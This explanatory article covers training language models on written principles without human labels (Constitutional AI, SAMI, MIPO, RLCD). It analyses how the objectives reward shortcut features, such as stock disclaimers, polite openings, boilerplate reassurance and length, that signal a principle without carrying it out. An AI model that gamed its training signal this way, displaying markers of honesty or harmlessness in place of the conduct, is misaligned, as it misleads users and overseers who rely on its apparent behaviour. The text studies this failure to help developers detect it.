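# Shortcut Features in Label-Free Training on Principles

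## What are label-free principle training and shortcut features?

Label-free principle training is a group of methods for training a language model to follow written principles without asking people to judge its responses. The developer writes one principle describing how the model should behave, such as "summaries should be concise", or a short list of principles, called a constitution. An automatic procedure turns this text into a training signal. In the best-known example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to avoid harmful answers, using sixteen written principles instead of human judgments of harm.

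A shortcut feature is a property that helps a model score well on a training objective but fails when it no longer accompanies the property the developer wanted, as it usually does. In principle training, the likely shortcuts are wording, tone, length and format. A model may learn to change these without changing the conduct the principle describes.

### Language models and preference labels

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a query $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

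$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for a long response, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the response's log probability. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02 and log probability of about −3.9. The closer the log probability is to zero, the more likely the model is to write that response. The log probability also depends on the text before the response. "Arr, matey" is a very improbable way to begin a summary, but much less improbable after an instruction to talk like a pirate. Label-free methods use this kind of dependence, which is already present in the model before label-free training begins.

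Pretraining sets the probabilities by having the model predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, answers the same prompt in two sentences. Fine-tuning trains the network further on much less data, making wanted responses more probable and unwanted ones less probable.

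Someone has to determine which responses are wanted, and the usual instrument is the human preference label. An annotator reads a query with two responses and marks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$ so that the gap between two scores predicts the annotator's choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

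A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Why developers want to do without labels

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement from an AI model. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness. At those prices, they would have cost less than $2,000, and the same number of human comparisons would have cost about $183,000 or more. A developer who changes the desired behaviour also has to collect new labels. It is also hard to tell from labels what behaviour is intended,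 because nobody can read through tens of thousands of private choices and summarise them, while a list of sixteen principles is short enough for anyone to read.

People also judge some tasks badly. An annotator who cannot follow proofs, for example, will tend to pick whichever proof looks right. Bai and colleagues wanted methods that would still work as AI systems reach or pass human ability. Four years later, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) make a similar case in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*. They add that much intelligent work cannot be checked automatically, so developers cannot simply replace the annotator with a program that verifies answers.

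Methods differ in how much human judgement they remove. Constitutional AI kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and dropped human labels only for harm. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) went further and fine-tuned pretrained models without preference labels or example responses from people.

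Human annotators usually have a rough idea of what the developer wants, so they can reject a response that fits the wording of a principle but misses its point. Without them, nobody in the training loop can make that correction. Bai and colleagues warn of a related danger, that by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not properly tested and observed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. The bias is the greater worry here, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while the model can learn a consistent error.

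Human labels are not a reliable fix, though. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to engage with controversial questions. The labels caused this fault, but the researchers noticed it by reading what the model wrote. For the next round of comparison tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one.

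### Three families of methods

In one family of methods, which includes Constitutional AI, an AI judge supplies the preferences by reading two responses beside a principle and picking the one that fits it better. In another, the developer uses contrasting prompts to get one response in the spirit of the principle and one against it, and the method marks the former as preferred without comparing the two. The third family uses mutual information as the objective, so training rewards responses that reveal which constitution was in the model's prompt. This family includes SAMI (Fränken and colleagues) and MIPO (Nam and colleagues), which also uses contrasting prompts.

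An AI judge reads the responses, whereas the other two families of methods use the prompt each response came from and assume that it tracks quality. In *RLCD*, a method built on contrasting prompts, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made the paired prompts for harmlessness nearly identical on the surface (one pair differs only in "harmless" and "harmful"), so that the two responses should differ in that attribute and as little else as possible. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues against relying on the prompt alone, because models understand instructions imperfectly and sample their text at random, so the response from the "good" prompt may not be the better one. Its method adds a step in which the model scores its own responses.

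### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a developer has two constitutions. One asks for concise summaries, and the other, its antithesis, asks for long ones. A fair coin flip decides which constitution goes into the prompt. The model writes a summary, and a reader who knows the query but not the result of the flip tries to guess which constitution the model had.

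Before reading, the reader's uncertainty is that of a fair coin flip, which is one bit. If the summary always gives the constitution away, reading it removes all the uncertainty, and the response carries one bit. If the model ignores its constitution, the response carries nothing. In between, if every summary leaves the reader 90% sure of one constitution or the other, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the response carries about 0.53. In symbols, with $H$ for uncertainty (entropy), $C$ for the constitution, $Y$ for the response and $X$ for the query,

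$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(C \mid X) - H(C \mid X, Y).$$

This is the conditional mutual information, conditional because the reader already knows the query. This matters because a summary of a post about a breakup will mention the breakup under either constitution, so the mention doesn't help the reader tell which one was used. The conditional mutual information is at most one bit with two equally likely constitutions and two bits with four, however well the response follows its principle.

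An example from Nam and colleagues shows why mutual information is an appealing training objective. Two users ask a model to explain random variables, one with a PhD in mathematics and the other in seventh grade. A model that serves both well has to write two quite different explanations, so good adaptation leads to high mutual information between the response and the user's background. But a model could also get high mutual information without adapting its explanation. It could open one reply with "As a mathematician, you will appreciate" and the other with "Since you are in seventh grade", then give the same explanation in both. The replies would still carry the full bit of information about which user asked.

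### Shortcut features

Researchers knew of this kind of gap in image recognition well before anyone trained language models on principles. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images with the same arrangement very well, but when the shapes move to other positions, it does no better than random guessing because it had learned location, not shape.

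Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network might learn by which images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Calling an image a star whenever it contains a white pixel, for example, fails because moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on new images from the same source but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The intended rule, which here is to classify by shape, works on those images too. The usual practice of holding back some of the data for testing therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because the held-back data contains the same coincidence the shortcut relies on.

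The classic case outside the laboratory comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on scans from two American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the scans showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured how often the network ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana. Ranking scans from the first two systems by hospital alone gives 0.861, and a separate network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of those scans.

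Indiana contributed only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). Zech and colleagues also could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. A further experiment strongly supports the explanation. They drew new training sets in which only the pneumonia rate at each hospital varied. When the rates at the two hospitals differed roughly tenfold, the network scored higher on scans from those hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

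Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two conditions. The data must contain an easy feature that goes along with the intended one, and more data seldom removes it. The learning method must also allow any feature that separates the categories, as methods that learn by telling things apart generally do. This happens with text too. BERT, an early language model, beat chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not". Which rule counts as the intended one is, in their phrase, "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the star and moon images favours shape over location. Preference labels bring some of the annotators' view of the intended rule into training, but without labels only the written principle can specify that rule.

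The analogy with principle training is loose in one respect. An image classifier learns shortcuts from pictures that someone else made, whereas a language model in label-free training usually learns from responses it generated itself, so it can also produce the shortcut features.

### Surface markers and substance

A surface marker is a feature of wording, tone, length or format that signals a principle without carrying it out. The substance is the part of the response that does carry it out. For example, the principle might be "be honest about uncertainty", with the antithesis "sound certain about everything". Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions, nearly all correctly, and 50 hard ones, about half correctly. One version of the model ends every answer with "I may be mistaken, so please check this". Another answers the easy questions firmly and says it has about a 50% chance of being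 right on each hard one, so its user, unlike the first version's, can see which answers to check.

Mutual information gives the opposite ranking, with the stock disclaimer above the calibrated version. The disclaimer appears whenever the model has the principle and never when it has the antithesis, so every response carries one bit of information about which one the model has. The calibrated version also carries one bit on hard questions, where its hedging reveals the principle, but roughly zero on easy questions, where its firm answer looks just like the one the antithesis would produce. It averages about half a bit over the hundred questions.

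That case is invented, but real responses can look similar. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Fränken and colleagues include a sample recipe for pumpkin pie, written under a constitution that asks for "detailed and insightful" responses. The trained model introduces it as "a detailed and insightful recipe", then gives six steps that closely match the untrained model's six. This shows that a response can name a principle while its content stays about the same, though one sample cannot show how common this is.

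Some principles require only a surface feature, so any response with that feature satisfies them. The twenty summarisation principles in one of Fränken and colleagues' experiments include "use emojis" and "talk like a pirate", and a summary full of emojis fully satisfies the first. Success on principles like these is real, but it is weak evidence of success on a principle like honesty. Many principles are only partly about a surface feature. Brevity is most of what "summaries should be concise" requires, but a summary that is short because it leaves out the post's main point does not do what the principle's author wanted.

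## How does a written principle become a training signal without labels?

SAMI, MIPO and RLCD all change the model's prompt, collect the responses, and record which prompt produced which response. That record replaces the annotator's choice. Each method uses the record to compute a different loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### SAMI: matching responses to constitutions

Fränken and colleagues introduced Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information (SAMI) in 2024 to increase the mutual information between constitutions and the responses a model writes under them.

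First, a language model called the principle writer is given a short request that names a task and two principles, and asks for a definition and an antithesis of each. For summaries, the principles are "concise" and "comprehensive". Choosing either the principle or its antithesis for each of the two gives four constitutions: concise and comprehensive, lengthy and comprehensive, concise and incomplete, and lengthy and incomplete. Fränken and colleagues used Claude Opus as the principle writer in some experiments and the much weaker Mistral 7B Instruct in others. For dialogue, they shortened Claude's principles by hand.

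For each query, the program draws two constitutions, and the target model (the one being trained) writes a response under each. The prompt for these responses also includes an example in which a user thanks the assistant for following the constitution. Fränken and colleagues leave this example out during training, so the model has to produce the same behaviour from the constitution alone.

Next, the model scores every existing response under every constitution by computing the response's log probability with that constitution in the prompt. These scores form a grid with a row for each constitution and a column for each response. The diagonal contains the matched pairs, in which each response is scored under the constitution that produced it.

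Training is meant to raise the diagonal entries, which pair each constitution with its own response, relative to the other entries in the same row and column. A softmax turns each row of log probabilities into shares that add up to one, and a second softmax does the same for each column. The target in both cases is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In symbols, let $x$ be the query, $N$ the number of constitutions drawn for it, $c_j$ the $j$-th constitution, $y_j$ the response written under it, and $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ the probability the model gives to response $y$. SAMI maximises

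$$\mathcal{O} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over queries, constitutions and responses. The first fraction keeps the constitution fixed and compares responses (the rows). The second keeps the response fixed and compares constitutions (the columns).

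The column half is a standard estimate called InfoNCE. Computing the mutual information exactly would mean averaging over every possible response, which is infeasible. InfoNCE instead compares the matched probability with the average over a small sample. Its expected value is never higher than the true mutual information, so raising it raises a lower bound. The estimate can't exceed $\log N$ for $N$ constitutions, which is one bit when there are two.

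The row half needs the extra assumption that all the sampled responses are equally probable overall, because Fränken and colleagues derive it by running the argument in reverse, from response to constitution. This assumption is doubtful when one constitution asks for short summaries and another for long ones, since a long text is usually far less probable than a short one under any prompt. A smaller problem is that the bound holds for responses drawn at random from the model's distribution, but SAMI generates responses by always taking the most probable next token. Its objective is best read as a score inspired by mutual information, not as a guaranteed bound on it.

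### A two-by-two example

Suppose one constitution asks for concise summaries and the other for lengthy ones. The entries below are invented log probabilities in nats (natural-log units). To keep the arithmetic simple, the two responses are equally probable overall.

| | Response written under "concise" | Response written under "lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Scored under "concise" | −60 | −61 |
| Scored under "lengthy" | −61 | −60 |

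Each response is 1 nat likelier under its own constitution than under the other, which makes it $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. The softmax for the first column is

$$\frac{e^{-60}}{e^{-60} + e^{-61}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The other constitution gets the remaining 0.27. The second column and both rows give the same split.

The loss for each row or column is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the diagonal share, or $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. All four losses are equal, so their average is also 0.31. A model that ignored its constitution would get shares of one half and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The objective $\mathcal{O}$ is this loss minus the model's average loss, so this pair contributes about 0.38 nats. Other pairs can contribute less than zero, because some responses are more likely under the wrong constitution.

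Training then raises the matched log probabilities relative to the mismatched ones. The strength of this push is one minus the diagonal share, or 0.27 here. If the gap grows from 1 nat to 3, the share rises to 0.95, and the loss and the push both fall to 0.05. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model separates badly or gets the wrong way round.

The 1-nat gap is a sum over all the tokens in the response. The loss is the same whether the gap comes from a single word that is 2.7 times as probable under one constitution or from fifty words that are each about 2% more probable.

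### Why a few training steps can be enough

SAMI uses very little training. Fränken and colleagues trained the two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, for three iterations of 2, 4 and 6 gradient steps. Each gradient step makes one small adjustment to all the network's weights, here using 128 queries. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, was $5 \times 10^{-7}$. They trained Llama 3 70B on more varied principles and for twice as many steps.

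The final model moves even less than these numbers would suggest, because each iteration begins with a fresh copy of the base model. The finished Mistral 7B is only six steps away from that base. The earlier iterations matter because their models write the responses used for training, the first model for the second iteration and the second model for the third. If the first model responds to its constitution a little more clearly than the base model did, the second trains on clearer examples.

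Six small training steps on 768 queries can make a model act more consistently on a difference it already shows, but they are unlikely to teach it what concise writing is. Fränken and colleagues assume that the base model already has at least a weak link between principles and behaviour. With principles from the weaker principle writer, their estimate of the mutual information for summaries started at 0.10 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for Mixtral 8x7B, so the link was present but weak. After training, a GPT-4 judge preferred both models' summaries to those of their base models.

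The link has to exist beforehand because the loss cannot create it. If the base model writes the same summary under both constitutions, the two columns of the grid are identical and nothing in the loss pushes the constitutions apart. If the summaries differ, the loss strengthens whatever difference the model happened to produce. It contains no example of a good concise summary that could correct a poor one.

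With too much training, the model can raise the objective by writing what Fränken and colleagues call "gibberish", so the small number of steps is also a safeguard. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the base model's behaviour, but they left it out because it didn't help in early tests and made the algorithm more complicated.

### MIPO: preference pairs from right and wrong contexts

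MIPO (Mutual Information Preference Optimization) uses ordinary preference training, with pairs that no one has judged. Nam and colleagues designed it mainly for personalisation, where the prompt contains a query $x$ and a user context $c$, such as "I have a math PhD". A constitution could replace the user context without changing the mathematics.

The model generates the chosen response $y^+$ with the right context in its prompt. It generates the rejected response $y^-$ to the same query with the context missing or replaced by that of another user picked at random. For tasks such as mathematics, which have no separate context, the rejected response answers a different question.

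The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen starting model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. DPO gives each response the score

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}$$

This measures how much training has raised the response's probability, scaled by a constant $\beta$, which Nam and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss is

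$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + e^{r(y^-)}}$$

The fraction is the same formula that reward models use to predict an annotator's choice. It is also InfoNCE with one matched and one mismatched response. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for DPO on human preferences. That result supports the algebra but not the claim that prompts can replace labels, because people or another trusted source had already said which response was better.

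The link to mutual information comes from asking which scores would make this loss as small as possible. Imagine a reader who sees two responses and knows that the model wrote one with the context and the other without it. The best clue is how much more probable each response is with the context than without. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is

$$r^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

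plus a constant that cancels when the two responses are compared. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the context. It is positive for a response that the context makes more probable and negative for one that the context makes less probable. Its average over contexts and responses is the conditional mutual information.

Setting DPO's score equal to the ideal one shows where training is heading:

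$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. Suppose the starting model assigns two responses equal probability for the mathematician, and the context makes one of them 1 nat more probable without affecting the other. At the end point of training, the first would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the second. Actual training probably stops far short of this. Nam and colleagues usually made one pass through 3,600 to 7,294 examples, four at a time, with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. This takes about 900 to 1,800 steps, still far more than SAMI takes.

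Both probabilities in the ideal score come from the frozen model, so the target doesn't change during training. SAMI, by contrast, measures its objective on the model it is training. Nam and colleagues expected a fixed target to be harder to game, because the model being trained can't raise a response's score by distorting its own probabilities. A fixed target can still favour a surface marker. If the starting model is much more likely to write "As a mathematician, you will appreciate" when the context mentions a PhD, that opening has high pointwise mutual information before training begins.

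The choice of rejected response also affects the target. The derivation requires rejected responses that represent the average over all user contexts. Nam and colleagues treat a prompt with no context as equivalent to that average, but without a context a language model may write one generic answer, whereas the average would be a mixture of tailored ones. Using a random user's context avoids this problem, but a single user gives a noisy estimate of the population average.

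### RLCD: a reward model trained on opposed prompts

RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation) came before both of these methods and doesn't use mutual information. Yang and colleagues write two versions of each prompt, one that encourages the desired attribute and one that encourages its opposite. For helpfulness, they put "giving a helpful response" or "giving an unhelpful response" in parentheses just before the assistant's reply. Earlier replies in the same conversation get the opposite description, which sharpens the contrast. For harmlessness, they write sixteen such pairs and pick one at random each time.

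The base model writes a response $o_+$ to the positive prompt and $o_-$ to the negative one. The program always labels $o_+$ as preferred, regardless of what the responses contain. Yang and colleagues collect pairs from about 40,000 conversations for each task and train a reward model on them. The loss has the same form as MIPO's, with $o_+$ and $o_-$ in place of $y^+$ and $y^-$, but the scores $r$ come from the reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human labels.

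The automatic labels are often wrong. Yang and colleagues checked them against a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When LLaMA 7B wrote the responses, the labels matched the reward model's preferences on 54% of the harmlessness pairs and 68% of the helpfulness pairs. With LLaMA 30B, agreement rose to 60% and 74%. The reward model also makes mistakes, but 54% is barely better than chance. Labels from an AI judge of the same size did worse on every comparison, with 44% and 56% at the smaller scale.

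Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for labelling by prompt. They represent each response's quality as a single number drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the prompt. If the two centres are three standard deviations apart, the prompt gives the right label for 57.4% of pairs that are nearly tied in quality. When both responses come from one ordinary prompt, an AI judge with errors as large as the spread in quality would be right for 52.8% of near-ties. The argument explains why prompt labels can be more accurate than a weak judge's, but it doesn't account for shortcuts because it assumes that responses differ only in quality, and not in features such as their openings or lengths.

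Unlike the other two methods, RLCD is also meant to make the model more helpful or less harmful without any special prompt, because its reward always favours the positive side. SAMI trains the model to follow whichever constitution it is given, including the antitheses. One of the dialogue constitutions includes the instruction to "disregard ethical and legal integrity", and following it counts as success just as following its opposite does.

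### What the paired responses have in common

The three losses use matched and mismatched responses and include no description of the intended behaviour, so training can exploit any difference between the responses. A feature that both responses share can't help to tell them apart. Choosing what to hold constant therefore replaces some of the work an annotator would otherwise do.

| Method | Source of the mismatched response | Shared by both responses |
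|---|---|---|
| SAMI | Another constitution | Query and model |
| MIPO, missing context | No user context | Query and model |
| MIPO, random context | Another user's context | Query, model and the presence of a context |
| MIPO, reshuffled | The chosen response from another example | Model only |
| RLCD | The opposite description | Conversation, model and most of the prompt's wording |

Reshuffling is a version of MIPO that saves compute by reusing one example's chosen response as the rejected response for another. The two responses then usually answer different queries, so a model can do well by separating them on subject matter alone, ignoring the user. Nam and colleagues compared reshuffling with leaving the context out and with using a random context, on four models and three personalisation datasets, with a language model as judge. Leaving the context out beat reshuffling in all twelve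 combinations, and a random context beat reshuffling in nine. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5 1.5B on one benchmark, where the win rate was 41% with reshuffling and 75% with missing contexts. Nam and colleagues explain the results the same way, saying that for personalisation the two responses should differ only in the user context.

They also tried strings of random letters and digits as rejected responses. These strings are very easy to tell apart from real answers, but they worked worse than real responses on all four models. For Llama 3.2 1B, using them gave no improvement over just putting the user's context in the prompt.

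Missing and random contexts allow different shortcuts. A sentence such as "Thanks for telling me about your background" fits any user who has supplied a context. Training with missing contexts could reward it, because it would distinguish a response written with a context from one written without. With random contexts, the sentence could appear in both responses, so it would earn little reward. This follows from how the pairs are built, but Nam and colleagues did not test it.

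SAMI holds the query fixed, but its constitutions can differ in several ways at once. Of the six pairs among the four summarisation constitutions, two differ in both principles. The wording also adds differences. Claude Opus's antithesis to "concise" calls for summaries that are "lengthy, meandering" and use "convoluted, repetitive language", so a model could tell the two sides apart by clarity as well as length. Similarly, the harmless dialogue constitution calls for "detailed and insightful alternative solutions" to dangerous requests, while the harmful one calls for a "direct and uncensored response". Offering an alternative and avoiding a direct answer both become signs of harmlessness, whether or not the request was dangerous.

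RLCD controls the wording of its prompts most tightly, but an unplanned difference still got through. In early experiments, Yang and colleagues included many references to politeness in the prompts, and the model quickly learned to increase its reward by opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They then removed many of the references. Fränken and colleagues similarly removed responses that began with "I'm sorry" when generating dialogue data for SAMI, so that the model would not overfit to evasive answers. In both cases the researchers had to recognise a particular phrase as a problem before they could correct for it.

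In all three methods, the same model writes both responses in a pair. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. The developers tried two kinds of preference pairs to teach their model to refuse unsafe requests. In one, a person wrote the chosen refusal and the model wrote the rejected answer. In the other, the model wrote both, with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling it to refuse. The human refusals were improbable text for the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals did not have these side effects, so the developers used those.

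## Why can the objective be met without following the principle?

The earlier stock disclaimer example shows that a response can reveal its constitution without following it. Neither SAMI's loss nor MIPO's has a term that penalises this.

### A marker can use up the information

Suppose a response $Y$ consists of a marker $M$, such as a stock phrase, and the substance $S$. The chain rule of information theory divides the conditional mutual information between them:

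$$I(Y;C \mid X) = I(M;C \mid X) + I(S;C \mid X, M)$$

The term $I(M;C \mid X)$ is the information the marker alone gives about the constitution, and $I(S;C \mid X, M)$ is the information the substance adds once the marker is known. The second term can't exceed $H(C \mid X, M)$, the uncertainty that remains once the marker is known. If the marker always identifies the constitution, no uncertainty remains, so the substance adds nothing and the total is already at its maximum.

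With two equally likely constitutions, the amounts in bits are:

| What the model does | Revealed by the marker | Added by the substance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its constitution, uses no marker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows its constitution, uses a marker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores its constitution, uses a marker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows its constitution unevenly, uses no marker | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

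In the last row, a reader would be 90% sure from the substance which constitution the model had. This model tries to follow its constitution, yet it scores about half as much as the model that only displays a phrase.

When the marker is less reliable, the substance can still add some information. If the marker makes the reader 90% sure, the substance can add at most 0.47 bits, and at 99%, at most 0.08 bits. Real responses don't divide neatly into marker and substance, since a feature such as brevity can be both.

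The chain rule also works in the other order. If the substance alone identifies the constitution, a marker adds nothing, so the objective does not generally reward markers. But many principles make no difference to many queries. Someone who asks about wild dogs should get much the same answer under a "harmless" constitution or an "uncensored" one. The substance of that answer reveals almost nothing about the constitution, so only a marker can raise the score. Fränken and colleagues print a sample response to this question in which the trained Mistral 7B warns that wild dogs should not be kept as pets. The base model's answer has no such warning. The warning is what a marker of harmlessness would look like on a harmless query, though the constitution also called for detail, which could explain the extra sentence.

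Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the principle means. If a model writes long summaries when its constitution says "concise" and short ones when it says "lengthy", its responses reveal as much about the constitution as an obedient model's do. For the same reason, the objective cannot represent that one principle matters more than another.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) describes a possible case of this last problem in mathematics. Govande trained Mistral 7B with SAMI on one principle about format, "Write in LaTeX" (a typesetting language), and one about reasoning, "Think step by step". Accuracy on grade-school word problems rose by 1.1%, compared with 3.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the responses that followed the desired principles. Govande suspected, but did not test, that the gain was smaller because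 the loss gave the two principles equal weight, although only the reasoning one matters much for accuracy.

Response length may also explain why the objective can be met without following the principle. To sharpen the contrast, Govande kept only pairs in which the step-by-step response was at least three times as long as the concise one. A reader could therefore sort every pair by length alone, and good reasoning in the longer response would do little more to improve the score on the objective.

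### The ceiling on the objective

The InfoNCE estimate can't exceed $\log K$ for $K$ constitutions. Each term in the estimate is the log of a ratio: the response's probability under its matched constitution, divided by its average probability under all $K$ constitutions. Because that average includes the matched probability, the ratio is at most $K$, which it reaches when every other constitution gives the response zero probability. This limit applies to every term, so sampling noise can't push the estimate above it.

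Researchers who use contrastive losses usually treat the ceiling as a measurement problem. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) calls it the "log-K curse". *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which uses InfoNCE in physics, notes that the estimate is too low when $K$ is small compared with the information present. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that in that case a powerful enough network should reach about $\log K$ within a few passes through the data.

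The ceiling also limits how much a model can gain in principle training by following its constitution more fully. SAMI compares two constitutions per query, so the ceiling is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or one bit. In the experiment with Llama 3 70B, each constitution combined two of fifteen training principles, and each principle could appear as itself or as its antithesis, giving 420 possible constitutions. A summary could theoretically reveal 8.7 bits about which constitution the model had, but the training comparison can reward at most one bit.

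One of the sample constitutions from that experiment asks for empathy and pirate jargon. If the alternative asks for indifference and formal language, "Ahoy matey" is enough to identify the model's constitution, and showing empathy adds no reward. If the alternative asks for indifference but also for pirate jargon, only empathy can distinguish the two summaries. Because the program chooses principles and antitheses at random, some pairs will isolate each principle in this way. This prevents the model from substituting one principle for another, but it could still use a stock expression of sympathy in place of empathy.

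It would help to know how close models are to the ceiling before training, since a model already there can gain nothing from better conduct. Fränken and colleagues report starting values for Mistral 7B in dialogue of 1.27 on helpful queries and 1.91 on harmless ones (the set made up largely of requests for harmful help), but they don't give a unit or say how many constitutions they compared. Their published loss function uses natural logarithms and they trained on two constitutions at a time, which would put the ceiling at 0.69. Both starting values are well above that, so they must have been measured differently, perhaps by comparing all four dialogue constitutions.

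| Constitutions compared | Unit | Ceiling | Helpful queries (1.27) | Harmless queries (1.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nats | 0.69 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Two | Bits | 1.00 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Four | Nats | 1.39 | 92% of ceiling | Impossible |
| Four | Bits | 2.00 | 64% of ceiling | 96% of ceiling |

Both published values are possible only with four constitutions and a measurement in bits, unless they came from a different formula. For instance, averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of taking the logarithm of their average, gives a number with no upper limit. The published values therefore aren't enough to determine how close the base model was.

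If the last row is right, only 0.09 bits were left to gain on the harmless queries. Yet by the end of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the base model's in 77% of comparisons on those queries, so the bound would not have reflected most of the improvement.

The bound can also rise while the judge's assessment of the model gets worse. Fränken and colleagues report that the bound rose across iterations when Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the summarisation principles. After the first iteration, however, GPT-4 judged that the trained Mistral 7B followed the principles better than the base model in only 28.8% of comparisons. That figure then rose to 64% and 71%.

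These results are a reason for caution about using the bound to measure obedience. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss like SAMI's to reinforcement learning, with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial policies as the constitution, and offers a version of the InfoNCE bound as a "proxy for 'constitutional adherence'" that developers can track during training. By the chain rule, a model that recites the policies in its reasoning could score as high on this proxy as one that applies them.

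Seneque and colleagues also rank constitutions by an index based partly on such bounds. Their low-ranked constitutions have high lexical overlap, while the high-ranked ones have little overlap or describe a procedure. This pattern is consistent with an index that depends mainly on wording, but the procedures could also explain it. In their experiments with a model of about one billion parameters, the high-ranked constitutions led to steadier training and better benchmark results. The two benchmarks they highlight test scientific knowledge and truthfulness, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model followed editorial policy.

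### Why learning slows once a marker works

The chain rule describes which finished models score well. It doesn't say what a model learns along the way, which depends on the gradient. In the earlier two-by-two example, a gap of 1 nat between matched and mismatched log probabilities gave a push of 0.27. Now add a stock phrase to each response that is 5 nats likelier, or about 148 times as probable, under its own constitution. If the rest of the response keeps its 1 nat, the gap grows from 1 to 6, and the push becomes

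$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{6}} \approx 0.0025$$

The push multiplies the gradient for the whole response, so the substance gets about 1/109 as much training from this pair as it did before the phrase appeared, even though the substance has not improved. Training on the phrase shrinks by the same factor, but the phrase has already largely met the objective.

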